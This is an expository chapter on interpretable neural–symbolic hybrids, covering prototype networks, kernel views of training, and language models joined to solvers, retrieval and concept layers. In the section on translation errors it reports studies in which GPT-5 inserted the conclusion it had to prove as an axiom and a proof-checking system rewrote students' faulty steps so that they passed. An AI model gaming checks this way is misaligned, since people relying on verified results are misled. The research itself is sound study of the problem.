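Comparing parts of images narrows this down somewhat. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of a new image with stored patches called prototypes. It follows a suggestion by Rudin, one of its designers, that image networks should compare new cases with past ones.

1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of between 128 and 512 numbers, depending on the model.
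2. For each prototype, the model finds the patch with the smallest distance *d* to it.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that stops the score from becoming infinite when the match is perfect.

4. For each class, it multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total wins.

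Suppose ε is 0.0001 and there are two species of sparrow, each with one prototype for the head and one for the wing. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | *d*² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Species A, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Species B, head | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| Species B, wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |

Species A gets 6.32 points and species B gets 4.51, which the model converts into a probability of about 86% for A. A reader can see that B scored higher on the wing, but that A scored enough more on the head to win. It remains unclear why the squared distance was 0.02 for A's head and 0.30 for B's, because these distances summarise differences in hundreds of unnamed numbers.

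Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns its features and prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, there are penalties when an image has no patch close to a prototype of its own class and when its patches are close to prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype's stored numbers with those of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so the prototype can be shown as a picture. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the model rarely uses the absence of one species' features as evidence for another species.

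The bird dataset CUB has 200 species, and Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes. The model therefore computes 2,000 similarity scores for every photograph, and checking the whole prediction means going through all of them. To see only why one species scored higher than another, a reader can compare the ten prototypes for each, provided that each species' weights on other species' prototypes are close to zero.

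Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks and compared each version with the plain network, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Network | Plain | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four. The best plain network beat the best single ProtoPNet by about two percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the reader then has 6,000 prototypes to inspect. All six networks date from the mid-2010s, so the table doesn't show how prototypes would affect the accuracy of a newer one.

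Unlike a concept bottleneck, ProtoPNet needs only the species of each bird, not labels for wings or beaks, so its prototypes have no names. A reader sees a box around part of a photograph and has to decide what it represents.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. The third depends on what the network learned, and Chen and colleagues supported it by inspecting examples. They found that the patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the head of an albatross or a yellow stripe on a warbler's wing. Prototypes that matched several species were usually pieces of background, and the model can prune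 these prototypes automatically. Chen and colleagues explicitly chose not to measure interpretability and pointed instead to the resemblance between the model's reasoning and a person's.

### Prototypes in a tree

Two thousand comparisons are a lot to read. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, reduce the number with ProtoTree, which puts one prototype at each node of a decision tree. If *d* is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch in the image, the image goes right with probability

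$$p(\text{right}) = e^{-d},$$

and left with the remaining probability. A distance of 0.2 gives 82% for going right, and a distance of 1.5 gives 22%. Going right means that the part is present and going left means that it is absent. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager from a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

The tree for CUB starts with nine levels, which gives 512 leaves and 511 nodes. After training, most leaves either point to one species or spread their probability almost evenly over all 200. Nauta and colleagues remove the uninformative leaves and the nodes that lead only to them. About 202 prototypes remain, roughly one per species, and accuracy hardly changes.

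Like Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, a ProtoTree sends every image down all branches at once during training. After training, it can follow only the likelier branch at each node. This lowered accuracy only from 82.20% to 82.07% and gave the same answer as the full calculation for 98.7% of images, whereas the same change sometimes lowered the accuracy of neural-backed decision trees by several points. The path a person reads can therefore be the whole calculation from the features onward. It has 8.3 steps on average and at most nine.

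A single ProtoTree scored 82.2% on CUB, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. The tree may not explain the three-point gain, because ProtoTree took its features from a different, larger network that had already been trained on photographs of plants and animals. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2%, close to the 87.5% of the best uninterpretable model in the comparison, but reading a prediction from the five trees takes up to 45 steps.

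The trees also made some of the model's mistakes visible. One node separated grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. Another tree used a patch of sky to help identify a nuthatch. These rules resemble the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, and a birdwatcher could object to them without understanding the network. However, Nauta and colleagues report that prototypes near the root, which most predictions pass through, are sometimes less clear and less meaningful, probably because one patch has to divide many species into two groups.

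### A trained network as a sum over its training examples

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree require a special design. Another line of work shows that ordinary networks already have a form that resembles comparison with past cases. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for a network whose last layer multiplies its features by a table of weights. Let **f**ₜ be the features of a new input and **f**ᵢ those of training example *i*. The network's score for a class, before its conversion into a probability, is

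$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{f}_t), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\,\text{score}_i},$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L*ᵢ is the error on example *i*, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer.

The proof is short. Once training has converged, no small change to the last layer's weights reduces the training error plus the penalty, so the gradients of the two cancel. The penalty's gradient is proportional to the weights, so the weights must equal a sum of the training examples' features, each multiplied by its α. Multiplying that sum by the new input's features gives the formula.

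For the usual classification error, α is proportional to the difference between the label (1 or 0) and the probability the network gave. Suppose a training photograph of a deer got a probability of 0.7 for "deer", and one of an antelope got 0.2. With 2λ*n* set to 1 for simplicity, their values of α are 0.3 and −0.2. If a new image has a feature similarity of 4 to the first and 5 to the second, they contribute 1.2 and −1.0 to its score for "deer". An example that the network classifies correctly with complete certainty contributes nothing, however similar it is. The examples with the most weight therefore tend to be those the network predicted less accurately, which may not be the ones a person would consider typical.

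The negative contributions can help explain errors. In one case, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset and tested whether α could help someone correct them. Checking examples in order of α uncovered as many wrong labels as an established method and led to better accuracy after retraining. A simulated user did the checking, so the experiment shows that the ranking is informative but not how well people understand it.

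The equation holds only if the last layer is trained with the penalty and training has converged very precisely. Many networks don't meet these conditions, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the original network. On CIFAR10, the refitted copy's outputs matched the original's almost perfectly, and the refitting took less than a minute. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method also depends only on the features that reach the last layer. The decomposition covers the network's final multiplication and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced those features.

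### Is every network a kernel machine?

Domingos extended the idea to the whole network. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) presents a theorem about gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, in which each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A kernel machine predicts with

$$y(x) = b + \sum_{i} a_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

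where *K* is the kernel, the *x*ᵢ are the training examples, and the numbers *a*ᵢ and *b* are fixed. Domingos argues that the result greatly improves the interpretability of a network's weights, because it relates them to stored training data.

The theorem starts from the gradient of the network's output, which lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Two inputs count as similar if their gradients point the same way, so that a change in the weights affects both outputs alike. Suppose a network has three weights, a training example has the gradient (2, 1, 1) and a new input has the gradient (1, 0, 2). Their similarity is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the output for the training example is 0.5 too low and the step size is 0.1, training changes the weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1, 1). The output for the new input then rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2.

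Adding up these effects over all training examples and the whole of training gives the final output. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, write the theorem as

$$y_{\text{end}}(x) = y_{\text{start}}(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\int e_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

Here *y* is the output before and after training, *m* is the number of training examples, *K*ₜ is the similarity of the gradients at time *t*, and *e*ᵢ measures the error on training example *i* at that time. The path kernel is the total of *K*ₜ over all of training. The formula is exact only if training takes infinitely small steps and uses all the data in each one. Real training takes larger steps, each based on a small random batch of examples.

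Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*. In Domingos's version, the numbers *a*ᵢ and *b* depend on the new input, which can make the model much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Domingos acknowledges this dependence, which arises because both the similarities and the errors change during training. The error on one training example might be 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second, for instance.

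| | Similarity, first half | Similarity, second half | Path kernel | Contribution | Weight *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.775 |
| New input B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.325 |

Both inputs have the same total similarity to the example, but the example counts more than twice as much for A. In an ordinary kernel machine, a person can list the most important training examples once and use that list for every prediction. Here they would have to recalculate it each time. Calling the result a kernel machine also means little by itself, because almost any function fits the form if its weights may vary freely with the input. This objection doesn't affect the main substance of the theorem, which is its formula for the contributions.

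Later work removes some of the assumptions. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks trained with a suitable error measure are exactly equivalent to support vector machines, a standard kind of kernel machine. The similarities stay constant during training in that limit but change in real networks, and Guo and colleagues note that the best real networks clearly outperform versions with a fixed kernel. The exact result therefore applies to a model that lacks much of what makes networks useful.

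In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) give an exact version for networks of ordinary size and training steps of ordinary length. At each step, they hold the training examples' gradients fixed and average the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The network then equals a sum of kernel machines, one per step. This sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the error responds to the output at a constant rate throughout training. A common classification error meets this condition if the conversion into log-probabilities counts as part of the model. The network must also start with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The changing errors that caused trouble for Domingos become part of the kernel, because the gradient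 of a log-probability shrinks as the network's probability for the right answer rises.

The kernel reproduced a small network's outputs to the limit of the computer's precision. For handwritten digits, a good match required 200 calculations within every training step and a saved copy of the network from each step. Approximating each step with a single calculation, as earlier versions did, gave a poor match.

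Guo and colleagues extend Domingos's theorem to training methods used in practice, including random batches and Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Their formulas give the average output across random training runs, with an error proportional to the step size. The proof requires smooth networks, so it excludes those with ReLU units. With Adam, the similarity also depends on a running record of past gradients, so a reader would have to know that record too.

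Bell and colleagues also looked at which training examples contributed to particular predictions. On artificial data with three groups of points, the similarities did not follow ordinary distance, and examples near the boundary between groups counted slightly more than others. In most directions, the model became more confident further from the training data, the opposite of what people want from a kernel. Bell and colleagues conclude that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. A user would get small contributions from a large part of the training set rather than a short list of similar cases.

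### What counts as similar

When a nearest-neighbour method compares pneumonia patients by age and blood pressure, a doctor can object that it ignores asthma. The hybrids instead learn their measure of similarity, and training favours whatever helps to predict the labels. ProtoPNet's training does this explicitly, with two penalties that pull image patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. The explanation "this head looks like that woodpecker's head" therefore partly restates the model's classification of both birds as woodpeckers. Readers can still learn from it which part of the picture mattered, but not whether the match depended on the red crown, the shape of the beak or the lighting.

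Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge similarity differently from the model, and that the reason for a close match with a prototype is sometimes unclear. (A later section describes tests in which people's and the model's judgements differ.) One response is to explain the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method that adds information to ProtoPNet's prototypes, such as whether colour or shape was most important. This gives the reader a specific claim to check, but it is a post-hoc explanation of the network's features, so its faithfulness needs the same scrutiny as that of any other post-hoc explanation.

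Nauta and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, letting a person replace an unwanted prototype, such as the leaf, with a patch they choose. A birdwatcher could swap the leaf for a catbird's wing, and the picture in the tree would then show a sensible reason. The network would still determine which new images resemble that wing, and its matches might depend partly on the leaves around the wing.

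## Large language models joined to solvers, retrieval and concept layers

A birdwatcher has to correct a prototype tree with pictures, because the tree's parts have no names. Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, work in words. They can write facts, rules and programs about almost any subject, as well as reasons for their answers (a "chain of thought"). But these reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer, which runs through billions of unnamed weights. Researchers have therefore joined language models to the same kinds of readable parts that they joined to smaller networks.

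### From a question to a program

In one common design, the language model translates a question into a formal language and a solver, an ordinary program that applies logical rules exactly, works out the answer. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, illustrates the translation with sentences about a farmer called Sam. Suppose a text states that Sam owns seven cows and that he is rich if he owns more than five. Asked whether Sam is rich, the language model writes two lines for a solver called Clingo:

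`cows_owned(sam, 7).`

`rich(sam) :- cows_owned(sam, Number), Number > 5.`

The solver then takes three steps.

1. It matches the first condition of the rule with the fact about Sam and sets Number to 7.
2. It checks that 7 is greater than 5.
3. Both conditions hold, so it adds `rich(sam)` to the facts, and the answer is yes.

This trace is faithful to the solver, because these steps produced the answer. A reader can also predict that the answer would change if the 7 became a 4. If the text were instead about Sam looking after seven cows for a neighbour, and the language model still wrote the same two lines, the trace would be identical and every step would still be valid, but the answer would have no basis in the text. The trace doesn't show why the model wrote "owned". To find the error, someone has to compare the program with the original text, which is easy for this two-line program but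 would be much harder for one with two hundred lines.

### Errors in translation

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested how often this goes wrong. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to prove or refute. The models wrote their translations and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When a model wrote the translation and proof together and chose its own answer, 94% to 98% of its definite answers were right.

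Lean can accept a proof even when the text has been mistranslated. In a conclusion about "a design by Max", DeepSeek-R1 translated the relation as "Adores", as if Max admired the design instead of creating it, and Lean accepted the proof. A second language model, which Kim and colleagues used to look for bad translations, also missed the error.

They also tried fixing the translation before the proof began, which should make the process easier to audit. GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 attempts, most often the conclusion it had to prove. Comparing the two stages can expose these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but when it went wrong, the mistake was usually in the translation itself, so the two stages agreed and comparing them did not reveal the error. Separating the stages also lowered accuracy from 70–87% to 59–76%.

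Newer models translate problems into Lean well. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a detector that flags a translated problem if it should have one correct answer but Lean accepts proofs of two. It flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true error rate may be higher, since a translation can be wrong without permitting two answers.

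Translation errors may also be more common in incorrect steps, which the checker is meant to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the faulty step would not compile. The system then repaired it during translation, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning, so the checker could approve a step the student had not written.

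### Accuracy with and without the solver

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares GPT-4o reasoning in words with GPT-4o writing code for a solver. The solver version was given an example of a translated problem in the first two rows of the table, but not in the last two. On ordinary arithmetic too, it did better with an example than without one, but still worse than GPT-4o alone.

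| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about who lives in which house | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary school arithmetic | 94.6% | 87.7% |
| Deductions from science facts | 81.8% | 27.4% |

A solver helps when the rules are explicit and the search is long. In the house puzzles, it can try a possibility, find a contradiction and go back, which GPT-4o did badly when reasoning in words. The science questions depend on background knowledge that the text leaves out, and the model often failed to write that knowledge down. Using a solver also takes more computing. He and Wang let the model rewrite its code up to ten times when it would not run, and in one setting 80 of 1,319 problems still had no working program. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table is a better guide to which problems suit a solver than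 to the size of the gain today.

One of their improvements was to show the model an example in which each sentence of the problem appears as a comment above the code that translates it. On the house puzzles, this raised accuracy with Python code from 38.1% to 71.7%. It should also help readers catch errors like the one about Sam's cows, because they can compare each sentence with the code directly below it, but He and Wang did not test this.

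### Symbols from a general-purpose model

Many large models accept images as well as text, so they can supply the symbols that DeepProbLog gets from a specially trained network. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data. They kept a hand-written program for each task and prompted models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the symbols. Their best system beat the best specially trained hybrid by 39 percentage points on questions about family relationships in a text, and by 15 on questions about pictures of simple objects. Specially trained hybrids won by 11 points on sums of handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves.

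Stein and colleagues argue that part of this advantage comes from symbols that are wrong. The leaf program is a decision tree that uses the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. They asked people to judge the trained network's symbols for the photographs that the trained hybrid classified correctly and Gemini's version did not. Only 16% of the symbols were right. In one case the network labelled a leaf's edge as finely serrated, which was hard to make out in the photograph but led to the correct species. This is a reasoning shortcut or something close to it, since an imperfect program can sometimes reach the right answer only from a wrong symbol. Gemini had learned the meaning of "serrated" elsewhere and was not trained on the program's final answers, so it was less likely to distort the word.

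That is a good argument for expecting better semantic alignment from general-purpose models, but the leaf experiment supports it less than it seems to, because it covers only cases that the trained hybrid won and doesn't measure how often Gemini's symbols were right overall. People also agreed with each other about texture barely more often than chance, which suggests that some of the program's terms can't be judged from a photograph. Clear symbols do help to locate a mistake. After one wrong answer about a green cylinder's material, Stein and colleagues could see that Gemini had labelled the cylinder as rubber and that the program had worked correctly. But a person still had to choose the symbols and write the program, and the researchers describe automating this as the main remaining problem.

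### Logic inside or outside the network

Chen's study compares one system that uses a separate solver with another that has logic built into the network. In the second system, every unit takes two inputs and learns to act as one of 16 logic gates, such as "and" or "or". Chen first confirmed that a single unit could learn each gate, then tested whole networks on two tables of data. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the logic network scored 78.6% and an ordinary network scored 75.3%. On census data about income, the logic network scored 84.8% and the ordinary network 84.9%.

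The other system answered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. A language model, Llama2-7B, wrote the relevant premises, a second model translated them into code for the solver Clingo, and Clingo derived the answer. The system was right 54.5% of the time, little better than guessing, while Llama2-7B reasoning in words was right 60.6% of the time. Chen attributes the lower accuracy to translation, because the solver is exact and both versions gather facts in the same way. For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", and the program can't compare them. A filter that allowed only valid Clingo code reduced the share of questions without an answer from 17.8% to 1.5%, but valid code can still have the wrong meaning.

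The two systems ran on different benchmarks because neither could handle the other's. Networks with built-in logic can't yet process ordinary language, and Chen considers language models unsuitable for learning from tables like the census data. Chen therefore bases the conclusion that separate solvers are more promising on the systems' designs. Chen argues that a solver lets the language model keep its broad knowledge and makes the reasoning easier to read. The premises still come from an opaque process, but Chen's defense is that we call a person's argument logical without knowing how their memory produced its premises. This is a fair point about logic, though someone deciding whether to trust a premise about a patient still needs to know where it came from.

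The comparison of readability also partly reflects differences in size. Chen observes that a person can identify any one of the breast-cancer network's 640 gates but can't follow a line of reasoning through them all. A program with 640 rules would be hard to follow for the same reason.

### A proof that computers have checked

Computers can check far longer chains of logic than people can follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

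Lean's users certified the proof a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked it separately. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it.

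The translation problem was much smaller here than in the program about Sam. Only the final statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts have vetted that statement, which is already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A misleading name for an intermediate step would make the proof harder to follow but would not make the theorem false. In a program that answers questions about a text or a patient, every premise has to be right.

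So people can be sure that the hypothesis is true and can trace any step back to the axioms, but they still have to work out why the argument succeeds. On its blog, the Lean community says it looks forward to work that helps explain the proof's new ideas, and Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove. Shorter code isn't necessarily clearer, either. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact one.

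If interpretability includes being able to check a result, this proof is a striking success for combining a language model with symbolic software. But like the decision tree that exactly copies a neural network, the proof is hard to understand because it has far too many parts, even though each part has a precise meaning.

### Retrieving examples and documents

When a language model supplies a premise from its weights, as in Chen's system, a reader can't see where the premise came from. Retrieval partly solves this problem by letting the model draw on stored text.

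The nearest-neighbour language model, kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the idea to every word. It goes through the training text and stores the network's features for each passage together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, it finds the stored passages with the closest features and combines their next words with the network's own prediction:

$$p(\text{word}) = \lambda\,p_{\text{neighbours}}(\text{word}) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{network}}(\text{word}).$$

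A neighbour at distance *d* has a weight proportional to *e*^(−*d*). Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Norway is", and the method finds three neighbours. Two continue with "Oslo", at distances 1 and 2, and one continues with "Bergen", at distance 2. Based on the neighbours alone, the probability of Oslo is 0.79. If the network alone gives it 0.40 and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 0.50. A reader can see that stored passages supplied about 40% of this probability and can look those passages up.

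Adding neighbours lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. But the model had to search a store of about 103 million entries for every word. Each search retrieved 1,024 neighbours, so a 200-word answer would draw on more than 200,000 retrieved passages. As in the deep nearest-neighbour method, the network's unnamed features determine which passages count as close.

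Retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the reader much less to look through. The system searches a collection for a few passages related to the question, and the language model uses them to write its answer. In one test against the same language model without retrieval, human raters judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the plain model more factual in 7.1%.

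People can also edit what such a system draws on. Lewis and colleagues tested one on 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using a Wikipedia snapshot from each year. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the snapshot matched the year in the question, and 12% or less when it didn't. Replacing the documents therefore changed the answers predictably, without any retraining.

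The original system calculated a separate prediction for each passage and averaged them, so a reader could in principle see how much each passage contributed. Many later systems give the language model all the passages at once and have it write citations into the answer. A person can open a cited page and check whether it supports the sentence, which is useful however the model produced it. But the model generates the citations along with the rest of the answer, so it may have taken a claim from its weights and attached a suitable source. A later section reports audits of how often this happens.

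### Named concepts inside a language model

Koh and colleagues described birds with 112 attributes, but no list of that length covers everything people write about. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of design principles and architectures, explains that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards useful information the listed concepts don't capture. Early versions for text avoided much of this problem by handling narrower tasks. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) mentions Text Bottleneck Models, which classify texts using concepts that a language model often proposes. It also mentions a 2025 design that brought concept bottlenecks to larger language models.

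Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present a general-purpose model with a concept layer, Steerling-8B. It has about eight billion parameters. To get a list of concepts, they collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label text with them. The concept layer sits just before the output. In simplified form, the score for each possible next word is

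$$\text{score} = \sum_i (\text{contribution of named concept } i) + \text{contribution of everything unnamed}.$$

If the concept "medicine" adds 2.1 to the score for "dose", "measurement" adds 0.8, and the unnamed part adds 1.5, the total is 4.4, and a reader can see that about a third of it comes from the unnamed part. The contributions add up exactly to the score but, as in other concept bottlenecks, they cover only the last stage of the computation. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes, much as a doctor can correct a value in the x-ray model.

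Allowing an unnamed part keeps the loss of accuracy small. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer and found that this loss did not grow with model size. Larger models also predicted their concepts more accurately and relied more on the named part. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. These results are encouraging, but they are computed scores, and the concept labels used in training came from another model, whose mistakes Steerling-8B could have learned.

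*Gated Concept Adapters* places concept layers at several depths inside a language model. The model learns the concepts itself, so nobody has to list them in advance. But the concepts start without names, so a person has to study examples to find out what each one means.

### Checkpoints before an action

Yang (2026) also proposes using several readable layers, in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. Yang wants people to be able to inspect and change a language model's intermediate values before it takes an action, such as paying out money. People must be able to understand what each value means without a separate tool, and the rest of the computation must depend on that value. Yang argues that a chain of thought fails the second condition because it need not reflect the internal computation, and that a single concept layer shows too little of a process with many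 steps.

Yang's proposal makes the model readable only at checkpoints and leaves the parts between them opaque. A network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the concepts overlap slightly, and giving every direction in the network a single readable meaning would lose most of that capacity.

In Yang's example, a system handles a customer's refund request, and the company can audit and change the refund amount at a checkpoint. Ordinary payment software can already hold back any refund above a limit, whatever kind of model requested it. Checkpoints would add more if they also showed the reason for the refund, such as whether the system classified the parcel as damaged or only late. An opaque network would still make that classification, so the company would need evidence that parcels classified as damaged really were.

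Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges that the proposal is hard to build. Existing models of this type mostly use small networks and a fixed series of steps for one task. A general version would need symbols for every subject a language model can handle. Cyc, a project that began writing such a set of symbols by hand in the 1980s, never covered that many subjects.

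## The argument that labels and small size do the work

Hybrids appeal partly because some of their parts have familiar names, such as "bone spur" in a concept bottleneck or "refund amount" at a checkpoint. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that such names make models based on logic, probability or causal diagrams look easier to interpret than neural networks when they aren't. Wentworth doesn't discuss hybrids, but if he is right, joining a network to one of these models adds little besides labels.

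### The sprinkler diagram

Wentworth's argument starts from a causal diagram like those of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models. In the diagram, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, which makes it slippery.

1. The diagram looks readable because every node has a familiar name.
2. The calculation doesn't use the names. The same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
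3. Replacing each name with a random string therefore leaves the model unchanged, although it now looks much harder to read.
4. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world.
5. For that purpose, a node labelled "tree" is no better than an unlabelled neuron. Either way, someone has to find out whether it reliably responds to trees.

The table shows one set of nodes under three sets of names.

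| Sprinkler model | Sleep model | Random strings | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Season | `qzv` | nothing |
| Sprinkler | Room temperature | `tfe` | `qzv` |
| Rain | Exercise | `mwo` | `qzv` |
| Wet sidewalk | Sleep quality | `xua` | `tfe`, `mwo` |
| Slippery sidewalk | Next day's productivity | `bkd` | `xua` |

Suppose that in the dry season the sprinkler runs on 60% of days, it rains on 10%, and either one always wets the sidewalk. The probability that the sidewalk is wet is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the probability that the sprinkler ran on a wet day is 0.6 / 0.64, or 94%. If random strings replace the labels, the model gives `tfe` a probability of 94% when `xua` is true and `qzv` has its second value. The arithmetic is the same, but the reader can no longer judge whether 94% is reasonable or notice that the model omits other causes, such as garden hoses.

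So names are useful. If the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying had not contained the word "asthma", doctors could not have objected to it. But a name helps only if it is accurate, and a wrong name can be worse than none. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

### What survives the renaming

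With random strings as labels, a reader can still see from the diagram that everything affects `bkd` through `xua`. They can also work out that on a wet day in the dry season, learning that `mwo` is true lowers the probability of `tfe` from 94% to 60%, because `mwo` already explains `xua`. The model is still simulatable in Lipton's sense. Interpretability here includes predicting what a model will do, so matching its parts to things in the world is only one aspect of it.

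Wentworth's comparison between a node and a neuron is also too strong for quantities that people record directly. A column of ages contains ages because a clerk entered them, and anyone can check a few against birth certificates. The difficulty arises when a model learns its own quantities. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning", because a network would also be readable if someone chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. Models like the sprinkler diagram are readable because a person designed them.

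This is a good correction, but the argument still applies to most hybrids, because a network usually learns the values of their symbols. Symbolic methods can also create unnamed parts without any network. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that learns what a grandparent is and creates a new relation, `inv`. Under one rule, a person is someone's grandparent if two steps of `inv` lead from the first person to the second. Two more rules allow a step from a mother to her child and from a father to his child.

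A reader can tell that `inv` means "parent", but only because they trust the words "mother" and "father". It takes more work to see that `r_1_1`, a relation in a learned rule about which professor advises a student, concerns joint publications from the same project. Gentili and colleagues asked language models to name such relations and found the results promising on a few hand-written rules.

But a language model given only the rules has the same information as a human reader. It can suggest the name "parent", but if a neural network supplies the values of "mother" and "father" from photographs, the rules don't show what that network responds to. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that language models are exceptionally good at proposing names and definitions for scientific concepts, but that a concept is useful only if it supports correct predictions and holds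 up in experiments.

### How many parts have no name

Labels matter less when a model has few parameters. Another commenter on Wentworth's post supposes that a probabilistic program needs M unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs N. The program is easier to interpret if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but nobody can interpret either model if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. If a person needed an hour to find out what each parameter does, the 5-parameter program would take five hours and the 5,000-parameter network about two and a half working years.

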